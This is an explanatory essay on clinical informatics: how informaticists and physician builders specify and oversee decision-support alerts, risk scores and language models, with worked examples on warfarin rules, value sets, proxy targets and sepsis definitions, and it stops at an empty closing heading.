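# What clinical informatics teaches about domain experts specifying and overseeing AI objectives

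## Who clinical informaticists are and what they work on

Clinical informatics is the branch of health care concerned with designing, adjusting and monitoring the information systems that clinicians use to treat patients. A clinical informaticist is a physician, nurse or pharmacist with training in that work. Most of the work is on the electronic health record, the software in which hospital staff write notes, order drugs and tests, and read results. The part of the record most relevant here is clinical decision support (CDS), which gives staff information or advice about the particular patient they are treating. AHRQ's *Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, an introduction from the US government's health research agency, covers a wide range of CDS, including order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a common situation), patient summaries and advanced tools that help with diagnosis.

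In *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2012) studied El Camino Hospital in California, which by 2008 had used computerized ordering for more than thirty years. Medicine therefore has a long record of domain experts telling software what to do and then working with the results, at first with simple rules and now also with AI models.

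### The people and their training

The senior informatics post in many hospitals is the chief medical information officer (CMIO), a physician responsible for how well the record system serves clinical work. Nurses have an equivalent post, and a few hospitals have one for pharmacists. Below them are the physician builders, practising doctors who have taken the software vendor's courses and have permission to change parts of the record system themselves. UC Davis Health (2025) has 11 of them, who work under the CMIO and each have a partner in the IT department. One built a form that gathers the key facts about children with diabetes, which staff previously had to search for in the chart. Thousands of clinicians have completed builder classes run by Epic Systems, the vendor of UC Davis's record system, according to Epic's *75,000 More Vaccinations with Help from Physician Builders*. Alberta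 runs a similar program, and Connect Care's *Clinical Informatics Builder Program Guide* lists customization, testing and surveillance among the builders' tasks.

Board certification is a separate and longer process. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), the umbrella body for specialist certification in the United States, approved clinical informatics as a subspecialty in 2011. The first examination was held in 2013, and the first cohort had 456 physicians, according to AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association. ABMS (2025) counted 2,972 certificates at June 30, 2025, in its *Board Certification Report*, some of them belonging to retired physicians. That is about three for every thousand certified specialists in the country. The two boards that award the certificate issued 222 new ones in 2024, down from 413 in 2017.

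A candidate for certification in clinical informatics must already be certified in another specialty, such as pediatrics or pathology. The American Board of Preventive Medicine also requires an accredited fellowship of at least 24 months, according to its *Clinical Informatics* page. Fellows study data analysis, machine learning, the design and evaluation of decision support, interface design and change management, according to AMIA. Until 2025, doctors could qualify through years of practical experience instead of a fellowship, and many of the early certificate holders did. The certification exam is multiple-choice and takes one day.

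Nurses got their own certificate earlier, in 1992. The American Nurses Credentialing Center counted 3,536 certified informatics nurses at the end of 2025. That year, 352 nurses took the exam for the first time, and 229 of them passed.

None of these certificates guarantees that the holder can change a running system. *Achieving ACGME Clinical Informatics Fellowship Accreditation*, one institution's account of setting up a fellowship, recommends training fellows to build in the record system but notes that the accrediting body does not require it. Conversely, a physician builder may have little informatics training beyond the vendor's course. The argument here concerns the mixed role, meaning a job that requires both domain expertise and the technical skill to change the system. Only some board-certified informaticists hold such a job.

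What people in mixed roles are allowed to do varies by hospital. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Physician Builder Policy* (2025) compares builders to a consulting service and the IT department to the primary service, which remains responsible for the patient (here, the record system). Entry-level builders commit about two full days a month, and more advanced builders at least four. Builders may change note templates and reports for their own clinical area without going through the hospital's governance process, but they may not move their own work into the live system. A paired IT analyst reviews, moves and tests it. Any build that involves decision support must start with an evaluation by an analyst who specializes in decision support.

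Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Physician Builder Program* gives the reason for wanting both skills in one person, who then knows what a provider wants the system to do and what the system can do. Ash and colleagues had found people working between the users and the technical staff at all seven organizations they visited. Of their 105 interviews and short surveys, 31 were with clinicians in this position, whom they called clinical "bridgers", and they recommended that hospitals create and formalize such roles. However, they had picked sites with a reputation for doing decision support well and had no weaker sites to compare them with.

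### One alert, taken apart

The basic unit of the work is the alert. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study, tested an alert that advises doctors to prescribe an ACE inhibitor to patients with heart failure. ACE inhibitors relax the blood vessels and lengthen life in patients whose hearts pump weakly. A hospital that wanted such an alert would have to settle at least the following (the details are illustrative).

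- Trigger: the event that makes the software check the rule, say a doctor opening the order screen for a patient on a ward.
- Inclusion criteria: an adult with heart failure, a latest heart scan showing that the main chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat, and no current order for an ACE inhibitor.
- Exclusion criteria: pregnancy, high potassium, very low blood pressure, a past episode of the throat swelling that these drugs can cause, or a prescription for one of the newer drugs that doctors now use in their place.
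- Recipient: the doctors on the team responsible for the patient's heart failure.
- Message: a line or two giving the reason, the relevant results and a prepared order.
- Responses: sign the order, decline and give a reason, or postpone.

An interruptive alert requires a clinician to respond before going on, while a noninterruptive alert sits in a list or side panel until somebody looks at it. A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it advises.

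Specifying who should receive the heart failure advice caused trouble in the usability study. Surgeons, and doctors covering another team's patients for a shift, considered the advice outside their job. They wanted to dismiss it for themselves while leaving it in place for colleagues. This is a reasonable clinical request, but it requires the software to store dismissals by person as well as by patient. The doctors also disagreed about format. A second-year resident who went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day preferred the noninterruptive version, while a first-year resident thought an interruption would help because the drug might otherwise go unnoticed until the team's rounds.

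The objective in a rule like this is explicit. Anyone who can read the criteria can work out when the alert will fire and challenge the rule. The software doesn't record the rule's purpose, which is to help more patients with heart failure live longer. That purpose exists only in the minds of the people who asked for the alert, and perhaps in meeting minutes.

### Risk scores, and how to measure them

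A risk score replaces the written criteria with a number. For example, a model might estimate which patients on a ward are about to deteriorate. Every few minutes, the software computes a score for each patient from the newest vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse or doctor if the score passes a threshold. To build the model, developers choose a target, the outcome it learns to predict (such as transfer to intensive care within twelve hours), and fit a formula to old records in which the outcome is already known. The model's objective is to predict that target as accurately as possible. Whether the predictions help anyone depends on the target, the threshold and what the staff do when the alert arrives.

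Three measures come up whenever people discuss such a score. Suppose a ward system scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 go on to deteriorate.

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Score below threshold | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, which here is 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 40 of 150, or 27%. Nurses who answer these alerts notice the PPV, because nearly three in four alerts are false alarms.

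The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well the score ranks patients before anyone picks a threshold. Pairing each of the 50 patients who deteriorate with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who deteriorates has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table only records which side of the threshold each patient fell on, so it allows only an estimate. In 33,600 pairs (40 × 840), only the patient who deteriorates is flagged. In another 12,800, both patients are flagged or neither is, and counting these as ties adds 6,400. The total is 40,000 out of 47,500, or about 0.84. Using the full scores usually gives a somewhat higher figure, because they also rank patients within the flagged and unflagged groups.

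A system can have a good AUROC and a poor PPV. If the same system were used on a quieter ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and its sensitivity and AUROC stayed the same, it would catch 8 of the 10 but raise about 115 false alarms. Only about one alert in fifteen would be for a true case.

### Language models

The newest systems produce text. According to *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, the main clinical use of AI in psychiatry in 2026 is writing notes, mostly with ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a record for the clinician to check. Other language models give advice when a doctor describes a patient and asks what to consider. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* contrasts these advisory models with rule-based alerts, which still make up most decision support and are often unspecific, badly timed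 and based on too little of the clinical context. A language model can take in more of that context and answer follow-up questions.

The objective of such a system is much harder to identify. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it further towards answers that score well with human graders or under a written marking scheme. The hospital usually gets the finished model and adds its own instructions ("write the assessment in two sentences; do not list a diagnosis the doctor did not mention"). People therefore define a good answer at three or more stages, and the hospital's informaticists control only the last. They also make other decisions about how the model is used, such as which parts of the record go into it, where the draft appears and who has to sign it.

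### The five rights

Clinical informatics has a checklist for decision support, which Osheroff and colleagues first set out in 2007, according to *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*. Good decision support has to get five things right: the information, the person who receives it, the format, the channel and the moment in the clinician's work when it arrives. The wording varies slightly between papers. *Bridging clinical informatics and implementation science to improve cancer symptom management* (McCleary, Merle and colleagues, 2024), for instance, lists "workflow" instead of "channel".

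Each item corresponds to something in the heart failure alert. The right information is relevant, evidence-based advice for this patient, which covers the message and most of the inclusion and exclusion criteria. The right person is the recipient. Format is the choice between a pop-up, a line in a side panel and a prepared order. Channel is how the advice travels, such as through the record system, a pager or the patient's own phone. Time is the trigger, since advice that is useful when a doctor is writing orders is nearly useless after the patient has gone home. *A lifecycle framework illustrates eight stages necessary for realizing the benefits*, a paper on patient-centered decision support, says that getting any one of the five wrong often means the support never reaches its audience. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, a guide to removing mistaken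 allergy labels from patients' records, recommends consulting a clinical informaticist before building any interruptive alert, so that somebody checks the design against the five.

As a checklist for a specification, it covers delivery well but purpose poorly. A team could satisfy all five items without writing down which outcome the alert should improve, by how much, or what result would count as failure. That omission may be tolerable for a written rule, because a clinician can read the criteria and see what they are for. A risk score or a language model has no such criteria to read, so the missing statement of purpose is the most important part of the specification. The checklist also covers nothing after delivery, such as who looks at the alert a year later.

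### Specification and oversight

Those gaps separate two jobs, specification and oversight, that the same people often do. A specification states what a system should do or maximize, in a form the system can act on. For the alert, it is the list of criteria and the rest of the design. For the risk score, it is the target, the data and the threshold. For the language model, it is the training objective and any instructions the hospital adds. Oversight means watching the system while it runs and having the power to change or stop it. The heart failure alert could be correct when it went live and wrong two years later, after cardiologists had moved on to a newer drug that nobody had added to the exclusions. Fixing it would require someone to notice the error and someone able to edit the rule.

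An informaticist who notices a problem does not always have the power to change the live system. At Vanderbilt, builders must fix problems in what they have built, but analysts move the fix into the live system and the IT department remains responsible for how the whole performs. This protects against careless changes to a shared record, which can affect every ward at once. But a doctor with both clinical and technical skills may therefore have a large role in specifying the system and a smaller one in overseeing it. Some organizations give informaticists more say. *Toward a Provider Builder Maturity Model to Empower Clinicians* (2025), which draws on three institutions that use Epic, describes a path from isolated "lone wolves" to informaticists who take part in the organization's decisions.

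Hospitals are now adding AI posts to their older informatics ones. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares the new chief AI officers to the earlier rise of the CMIO, and reports little evidence on whether frameworks for governing AI in health care work. Each day a builder spends on the record system is a day away from patients, and it also takes up an analyst's time. This raises the question of whether putting people with both clinical and technical skills between clinicians and systems improves the specification or oversight of those systems enough to justify the time.

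## Turning a clinician's request into a working rule

A rule usually starts as a one-sentence request, such as a pharmacist asking an informaticist to warn her if a patient on warfarin has no recent clotting test. The informaticist then has to find out what she means in enough detail for software to act on it. This work, called elicitation, involves identifying the questions the request leaves open, choosing data to represent each clinical idea, defining exceptions, testing the rule on past patients and usually revising it. Whoever does it makes dozens of small clinical decisions, which is the main reason to want someone with clinical training in the job.

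Warfarin slows clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes and to treat clots in the legs or lungs. The right dose differs from one person to the next and changes with diet, illness and other drugs. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so doctors adjust the dose using a blood test, the INR (international normalized ratio), usually aiming for a result between 2 and 3. The pharmacist's request is sensible, but it needs much more detail before it can work as a rule. The answers in the table are illustrative, and another hospital might reasonably choose others.

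| Words in the request | What they leave open | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "a patient on warfarin" | Does this include someone who took it at home but has no hospital order, or someone whose doctor has paused it before surgery? | A patient with an active hospital order and a dose due today |
| "clotting test" | Does a fingerstick test at the bedside count? Does a test that the laboratory has not finished? | Any INR result, from the laboratory or a bedside meter |
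| "recent" | A patient starting the drug may need a test every day, while a clinic patient with steady results can go up to twelve weeks | Within 24 hours in the first week of treatment, within 72 hours after that |
| "warn the pharmacist" | Which pharmacist, and at what time? | The ward's own pharmacist, at 2 p.m. |
| (nothing about wards) | Where should the rule run? | Adult medical and surgical wards, but not the emergency department |
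| (nothing about exemptions) | Who should never trigger it? | Patients receiving only comfort care at the end of life |

The time of the warning matters because hospitals often give warfarin in the evening, so that a doctor can set the dose from that morning's result. A warning at 6 a.m. would list patients whose blood the nurses were about to draw, and one at 8 p.m. would come after the dose. The request doesn't include a time, and most programmers, unlike any ward pharmacist, don't know this routine.

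Requests for hospital software are full of such gaps. *HiddenLens* (2026), which describes a language-model tool for finding them, gives the example of a requirement that a system respond "immediately" in an emergency and notify the "relevant staff". It doesn't specify a time limit, which roles to notify or what channel to use. Another requirement is that doctors be able to view records "quickly", which a developer might take to mean within two seconds.

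Software teams don't expect written requirements to be complete. *User-centered design and usability testing of RxMAGIC*, about a stock system for free clinics, quotes a typical user story, a one-sentence request in the user's own terms. In it, a pharmacist wants to know when an item falls "below a given threshold" so that she can reorder in time. Somebody has to supply the threshold later. *Agile methods in biomedical software development* describes a written requirement as "a promise to have a conversation", and none of the teams it covers tried to write complete requirements. This approach works if the person having that conversation with the user knows what to ask.

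### The codes behind the words

Software finds warfarin or heart failure in a record by looking for codes from standard vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT for diagnoses, RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests. A value set is the list of codes that stands for one clinical idea. The value set for warfarin has to cover every tablet strength and brand name, and the one for the INR has to cover both laboratory tests and bedside meter readings. If it omits the meter readings, the rule will report a missing test for a patient whom a nurse tested with the meter an hour ago.

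An author can write a value set as a plain list or as a rule over the vocabulary's hierarchy, in which each concept sits under broader ones. In *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes*, Chu, Kannan and colleagues (2019) compared the two for ten conditions in federal quality measures. Osteoporosis takes 42 entries as a list and one as a rule ("osteoporosis and everything below it"). Across the ten conditions, a hierarchy rule needed a median of 3 concepts and 5 minutes to build, against 78 concepts and 37 minutes for a list with the same contents, although the researchers estimated most of the list times from a formula. Existing public lists contained a median of only 35% of the concepts the hierarchy rules picked up, and 65% of the diagnosis terms clinicians could choose in the record. An alert built on a public list would miss any patient whose doctor had picked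 a term missing from the list.

Those percentages treat the researchers' own hierarchy rules as the correct answer, but sometimes more than one answer is correct. The public list for pregnancy had 156 concepts and mostly left out complications. The hospital's team wanted to find anyone who might be pregnant, so it included complications in its own value set, which had 1,262 concepts. The broader set is safer for a warning about a drug that harms a fetus, but it would be wrong for a count of uncomplicated pregnancies. Choosing between them requires knowing what the rule is for, so picking codes is partly a clinical decision.

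### What experts leave out

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. One of them, MYCIN, gave advice on treating serious infections. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring specialists' knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems, and the difficulty later became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, part of the group's account, uses "knowledge engineering" for the work of mapping an expert's knowledge into a program. The group built its tools either for knowledge engineers who would help the expert or for the experts themselves. Hospitals still face this choice when they decide whether an analyst should interview the doctors or a physician builder should write the rule.

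Some of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual ways of drawing it out, such as interviews, concept maps and thinking aloud, and points out that these still rely on experts to verbalize their own reasoning. It helps to ask about the work before asking about the software. For *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, researchers asked perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, to describe their tasks and decisions in detail. Two team members then wrote user stories from the recordings and revised them until they agreed.

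Experts also leave out things they could easily say but don't think of until a case brings them up. A pharmacist who has to list exceptions to the warfarin warning will probably mention patients who are dying and want no more blood tests. She may not mention patients with antiphospholipid syndrome, since she might see one only twice a year. The antibodies in this clotting disorder can distort the INR, so doctors sometimes monitor these patients with a different test. When the syndrome turns up in a list of false alarms, she will recognize the problem at once.

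Informaticists therefore run a draft rule on past patients before any clinician sees an alert. Suppose the warfarin rule flags 200 patients in the last three months of records, and the pharmacist reads 50 of their charts.

- In 20, a test was due and nobody had done it.
- In 15, a nurse had used a bedside meter that stores its results under a code missing from the value set.
- In 10, the doctor had told the nurses to hold the warfarin but had left the order active.
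- In 5, the patient was receiving only comfort care, but the doctor had written this in a note instead of entering the code that the rule looks for.

The PPV is 20 of 50, or 40%. Adding the meter's code and excluding held doses removes 25 false alarms and raises the PPV to 20 of 25, or 80%. The comfort-care patients are harder to exclude, because excluding everyone with a referral to palliative care would also exclude people who are seeing that service for pain and still taking warfarin.

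A careful team would also read some charts that the rule did not flag, because any missed cases would be among them. It might find a patient whose latest INR "result" was a message from the laboratory that the sample had clotted in the tube. The team would also check the revised rule on new charts, because the 80% comes from the same charts that prompted the changes and is probably too high.

### A trial of two beta-blocker alerts

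All this takes time, and many hospitals instead install the alerts that their software vendor supplies. Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, compared the two approaches in a randomized trial at 28 primary care clinics in Colorado. Both alerts were for patients with heart failure whose hearts pump weakly and who were not taking any of the three beta-blockers recommended for them. Both interrupted clinicians when they opened the patient's chart. Half the clinics were assigned the vendor's alert, and the others got one that the team had designed with clinicians and patients and then tested with users.

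The redesigned alert showed the patient's last three blood pressure and heart rate readings, which a doctor needs to judge whether the drug is safe. It included a note that asthma and chronic lung disease do not rule out treatment, and it offered the usual starting doses on the same screen. The vendor's alert showed only the latest measure of heart function and led to a separate screen with a long menu of drugs, tests and follow-up visits.

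The code lists differed too. Metoprolol comes in two forms, and only metoprolol succinate is among the recommended drugs. The vendor's alert did not fire for some patients on the other form, metoprolol tartrate, even though they needed to switch drugs. About a third of the patients in the trial were taking the tartrate. The vendor's alert also skipped anyone with an allergy to beta-agonists, the drugs in many asthma inhalers, which have the opposite effect to beta-blockers on the same receptors. The redesigned alert wrongly fired for two patients whose records listed a beta-blocker allergy under an abbreviation missing from its value set, though neither received a prescription.

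| | Designed with clinicians | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 106 | 59 |
| Patients | 61 | 26 |
| Clinicians | 87 | 31 |
| Alerts not dismissed outright | 66 (62%) | 17 (29%) |
| Alerts followed by a beta-blocker prescription | 15 (14%) | 0 |

The prescribing result is more convincing because the researchers checked it against patients' charts. The dismissal figures are harder to interpret. Only the vendor's alert had a dismiss button, but the researchers still classed 38% of responses to the redesigned alert as outright dismissals. The easiest way to close the redesigned alert was to accept it, which prepared an order for metoprolol succinate. Two clinicians accidentally ordered the drug this way, and the pharmacy processed both prescriptions, but neither patient collected them. The researchers left these two out of the 15. Some clinicians also disliked the extra information. One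 complained that the redesigned alert "vomited on me", and 5 of the 21 interviewed preferred the vendor's version.

The trial was small. The team had planned for 784 subjects but stopped early after an interim analysis found that the commercial alert had not changed any prescriptions. If the alerts were independent of one another, 15 in 106 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 22%, and 0 in 59 with anything up to about 6%. The gap is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from three percentage points to more than twenty. The uncertainty is even greater because some clinicians and patients triggered several alerts and the researchers had randomized whole clinics. They had planned to account for similarities between results from the same clinic, but they had so little data that they used a simpler test. Every clinic had one alert or the other, so nobody can tell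 how many of the 15 prescriptions clinicians would have written without an alert.

The trial compares ways of designing an alert but gives little guidance on who should design it. The same team built both versions and adjusted the vendor's version to fit local practice, so neither group of clinics shows what happens without informaticists. Trinkley and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the design decisions did not depend on local circumstances. For instance, any doctor starting a beta-blocker wants to see the patient's blood pressure. If they are right, a vendor that consulted clinicians properly once could give all its customers much of the benefit. Local informaticists would still have to make the remaining decisions and check the code lists against their own records.

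### Language models as rule writers

Elicitation takes clinicians' time, and several groups have tried handing parts of it to language models, which can also suggest changes to alerts already in use. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rules for sorting COVID-19 patients who sent in their symptoms and vital signs several times a day. A working system already did this with 41 rules written by emergency, trauma and infectious disease doctors. It labelled patients red for high risk, green for low risk, "uncertain" if data were missing, and amber by default. The researchers ran the models' rules on 3,277 past assessments of 109 patients and counted how often the labels matched those from the doctors' rules. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with the doctors' rules,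 whether or not those rules were best for the patients.

The researchers tested five general models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (o1-mini, Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet). They tried six prompt styles and ran each ten times. One style told the model to act as a clinician, another included sample rules from banking, and a third asked for a clinical protocol, then monitoring rules, then computer code.

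At first the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no list of variables, and many of the rules were about things like mask-wearing, curfews and hospital capacity, which don't help to judge how ill a patient is. Adding the banking examples helped, but only 6 of 20 runs produced rules that the researchers could apply to the patient data. Those rules agreed with the doctors' rules between 2% and 26% of the time. In later prompts, the researchers named the variables the doctors had chosen. Average agreement then ranged from 32% to 71% for the general models and from 36% to 82% for the reasoning models, with Grok-4 the best. For GPT-3.5 with the banking examples, the average rose from 17% in the usable runs to 43%. Much of this improvement depended on people having already elicited from the doctors which variables mattered.

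Agreement also varied widely by prompt and run, from 2% to 85% for GPT-4o. When the researchers read the rules, they found that some wrongly replaced an amber label with a red one and others failed to mark patients with missing data as uncertain. Some rule sets made "uncertain" the default where the doctors had chosen amber. The default determines whether a patient whom no rule clearly places counts as a moderate risk or an unknown one. That is a decision about safety and staffing, and a model can't derive it from general medical knowledge.

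In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to turn British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into executable rules. The model listed the clinical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules, so that a person could correct each stage. Three clinicians judged most of the translations correct. On 20 descriptions of pancreatic cancer patients written by oncologists, 89% of the system's recommendations were right, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have made. The most common error was dropping a detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also mishandled an instruction to scan a patient before draining the bile duct, because it did not represent the draining as a separate step.

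Better models have come out since and may already make fewer such errors. But the experts who wrote the guidelines had done much of the elicitation before the model processed the text. The software that ran the rules also treated any fact missing from the record as false, so if nobody had entered a patient's jaundice, the patient would count as not having it. Someone still has to decide how to treat missing information, and Gupta and colleagues expect expert review to remain necessary.

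Language models have quickly become better at drafting code lists. In *Retrieve, Then Classify*, Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write value sets from memory. Its average F1, a score that combines sensitivity and PPV and is 1 for a perfect list, was 0.105, and for lists of drugs it was close to zero. Nearly half the codes it returned appeared in none of the published lists used for the test. In *RASC+*, Mukherjee (2026) instead gave GPT-5 a pool of candidate codes, many of them from similar existing lists, and asked which ones belonged. The score rose to 0.549 across 3,744 value sets, and the model could not invent codes because it had to choose from the pool. It still missed about two in five of the codes in a typical published list. Some of the codes counted as errors may have been correct, however, because the published lists served as the answer key, and Chu and colleagues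 had found ten lists from the same public collection badly incomplete. A draft like this could save an informaticist much of the searching, but it would not settle whether "pregnancy" should include the complications.

Language models can also read the notes that coded rules ignore. Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026), in *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, modified a rule engine to send a yes-or-no question to a language model when a rule refers to free text. The two models they tried were right 72% and 93% of the time. In the warfarin example, this could catch comfort-care decisions that doctors had written in notes, but the rule would then contain a criterion that nobody could check just by reading it.

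Interviewing looks harder to hand over to a model. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, interview a simulated client about 101 website projects. The client revealed some requirements only when asked about them, and the best model uncovered 32% of these. In *From Chat to Interview*, members of the same group gave the interviewing model a structured map of topics to cover, which raised the share uncovered by up to a third compared with earlier methods. Website projects are very different from hospital work, and the first study has no human score for comparison. Still, the pharmacist's request resembles these clients' requests in that she left out most of what the rule needs.

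A model could also work from what experts do instead of interviewing them. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o conversations in which novice and expert maths tutors had responded to the same student mistakes, and asked it to write out the experts' steps. New tutors who trained with these steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who trained with steps that experts had described in interviews. Hospitals have years of records of what their doctors and pharmacists did, so this approach might recover some of their tacit knowledge. It is less suitable for a rule meant to change what doctors do. In the Colorado trial's clinics, doctors often saw patients with heart failure and did not prescribe a beta-blocker, and a model that learned from those clinics would have learned that pattern.

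## Choosing what a model predicts or maximizes

A predictive model has no written criteria for a pharmacist to challenge, so much of the clinical judgment in specifying it goes into choosing the target, the outcome it learns to predict. Developers usually pick an outcome already in the hospital's records. A bad choice is hard to notice later because the usual accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with that same recorded outcome.

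### Targets and proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the outcome people care about. Many targets in medicine are proxies, because hospitals record orders, test results and bills more reliably than they record how ill patients were. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the term "label bias" for training a model on a biased proxy instead of the ideal target.

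Suppose a clinic can offer regular nurse visits to two of its six patients with severe lung disease. It wants to pick the two who will be seriously ill for the most days next year. Nobody records how many days patients are ill at home, so a developer trains a model to predict emergency department visits instead.

| Patient | Predicted emergency visits | Actual emergency visits | Days seriously ill |
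|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The model predicts its target perfectly, and the clinic gives the places to A and B, who will be ill for a total of 35 days. D and E will be ill for a total of 70 days. D lives two hours from the hospital, and E has small children and nobody to leave them with. The model's AUROC for finding the patients with the most visits is 1. Its AUROC for finding the two sickest patients is the fraction of pairs it ranks correctly when D and E are each paired with the other four patients. It ranks only two of those eight pairs correctly, both involving F, so this AUROC is 0.25, which is worse than guessing.

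The proxy works well for patients A, B, C and F, who go to the hospital when they are ill, and fails for patients who don't. More data or a better algorithm would not help, since the model already predicts the proxy perfectly. To discover the failure, the clinic would need another measure of illness, or somebody who knows which patients stay at home.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want as much warning as possible. But doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, and there are too many past cases for physicians to review each one. Developers therefore need a computable definition, a rule that software can apply to patient records. Three such definitions are in common use in the United States.

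| Definition | Purpose | What it looks for | When sepsis "starts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, from an international group of experts | Identifying which patients with a suspected infection are likely to do badly; now common in research and model development | A culture and antibiotics, with worsening organ function | The earliest culture or antibiotic |
| SEP-1, from the agency that runs Medicare | Reporting on the quality of hospitals' sepsis care | Older signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, with organ dysfunction | Two or more signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction |
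| Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Counting cases for public health | A culture and sustained antibiotic treatment, with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |

In practice, each definition is more detailed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Sepsis-3 with two requirements. First, doctors must have ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient must have received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. Second, the patient's SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, must have risen by at least 2 points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

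Many of the differences come from what each definition was written for. Somebody counting cases can wait to see whether the doctors continued the antibiotics, and so leave out patients who turned out to have no infection, but a nurse at the bedside can't wait. Developers and researchers now use the three definitions to decide when an alarm should go off, though none was written for that.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of sepsis definition matters. They tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern United States. They had trained the model to predict Sepsis-3 using about 250,000 of the system's earlier encounters (single visits or stays), most of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient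 going home. From March to August 2024, the model scored adult patients every 15 minutes without showing the scores to staff. The researchers then checked the scores for 198,494 encounters against each definition.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
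| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before sepsis "starts" | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

At least 3,466 of these encounters counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. An alert during one of them would be correct under Sepsis-3 and a false alarm under SEP-1. How much warning an alert gives also depends on the definition, because each one uses a different event to mark the onset of sepsis.

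Precision is another name for PPV, and the area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average PPV as the threshold comes down to catch more and more cases. The model had its best AUROC on SEP-1 but its best precision on Sepsis-3. As in the earlier example of the quieter ward, PPV falls when a condition is rarer, even if AUROC stays the same:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ (sensitivity × incidence + false-positive rate × (1 − incidence))

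At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82.4% of cases and flagged 19.3% of the other encounters. With an incidence of 2.9%, that gives a PPV of 11.4%. At SEP-1's incidence of 1.2%, the same two rates would give a PPV of only about 5%. The actual PPV for SEP-1 was 6.8%, partly because the model ranked patients better on that definition, but reaching 11.4% at the same sensitivity would require a false-positive rate below 8%. Incidence is only part of the explanation. ASE cases were more common than SEP-1 cases, but PPV was lower for ASE because the model ranked patients worst on that definition.

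The AUROCs are also higher than they would be on a ward. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and most of those people are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, AUROC fell to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE.

The choice of definition depends on what the hospital wants. A hospital worried about its federal quality scores would care most about SEP-1, even though its approach is the oldest. One that wants to treat infections sooner might prefer Sepsis-3. Judged against physicians' chart reviews, Sepsis-3's infection criteria generally catch more true cases than ASE's do, but also more false ones. Dutta and colleagues came from emergency medicine, infectious diseases, population medicine and the hospital system's digital health department. Their comparison required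 clinical knowledge of each definition's purpose and the technical skill to turn all three into database queries, which they checked against 35 patients' records.

### The dispute over the first Epic Sepsis Model

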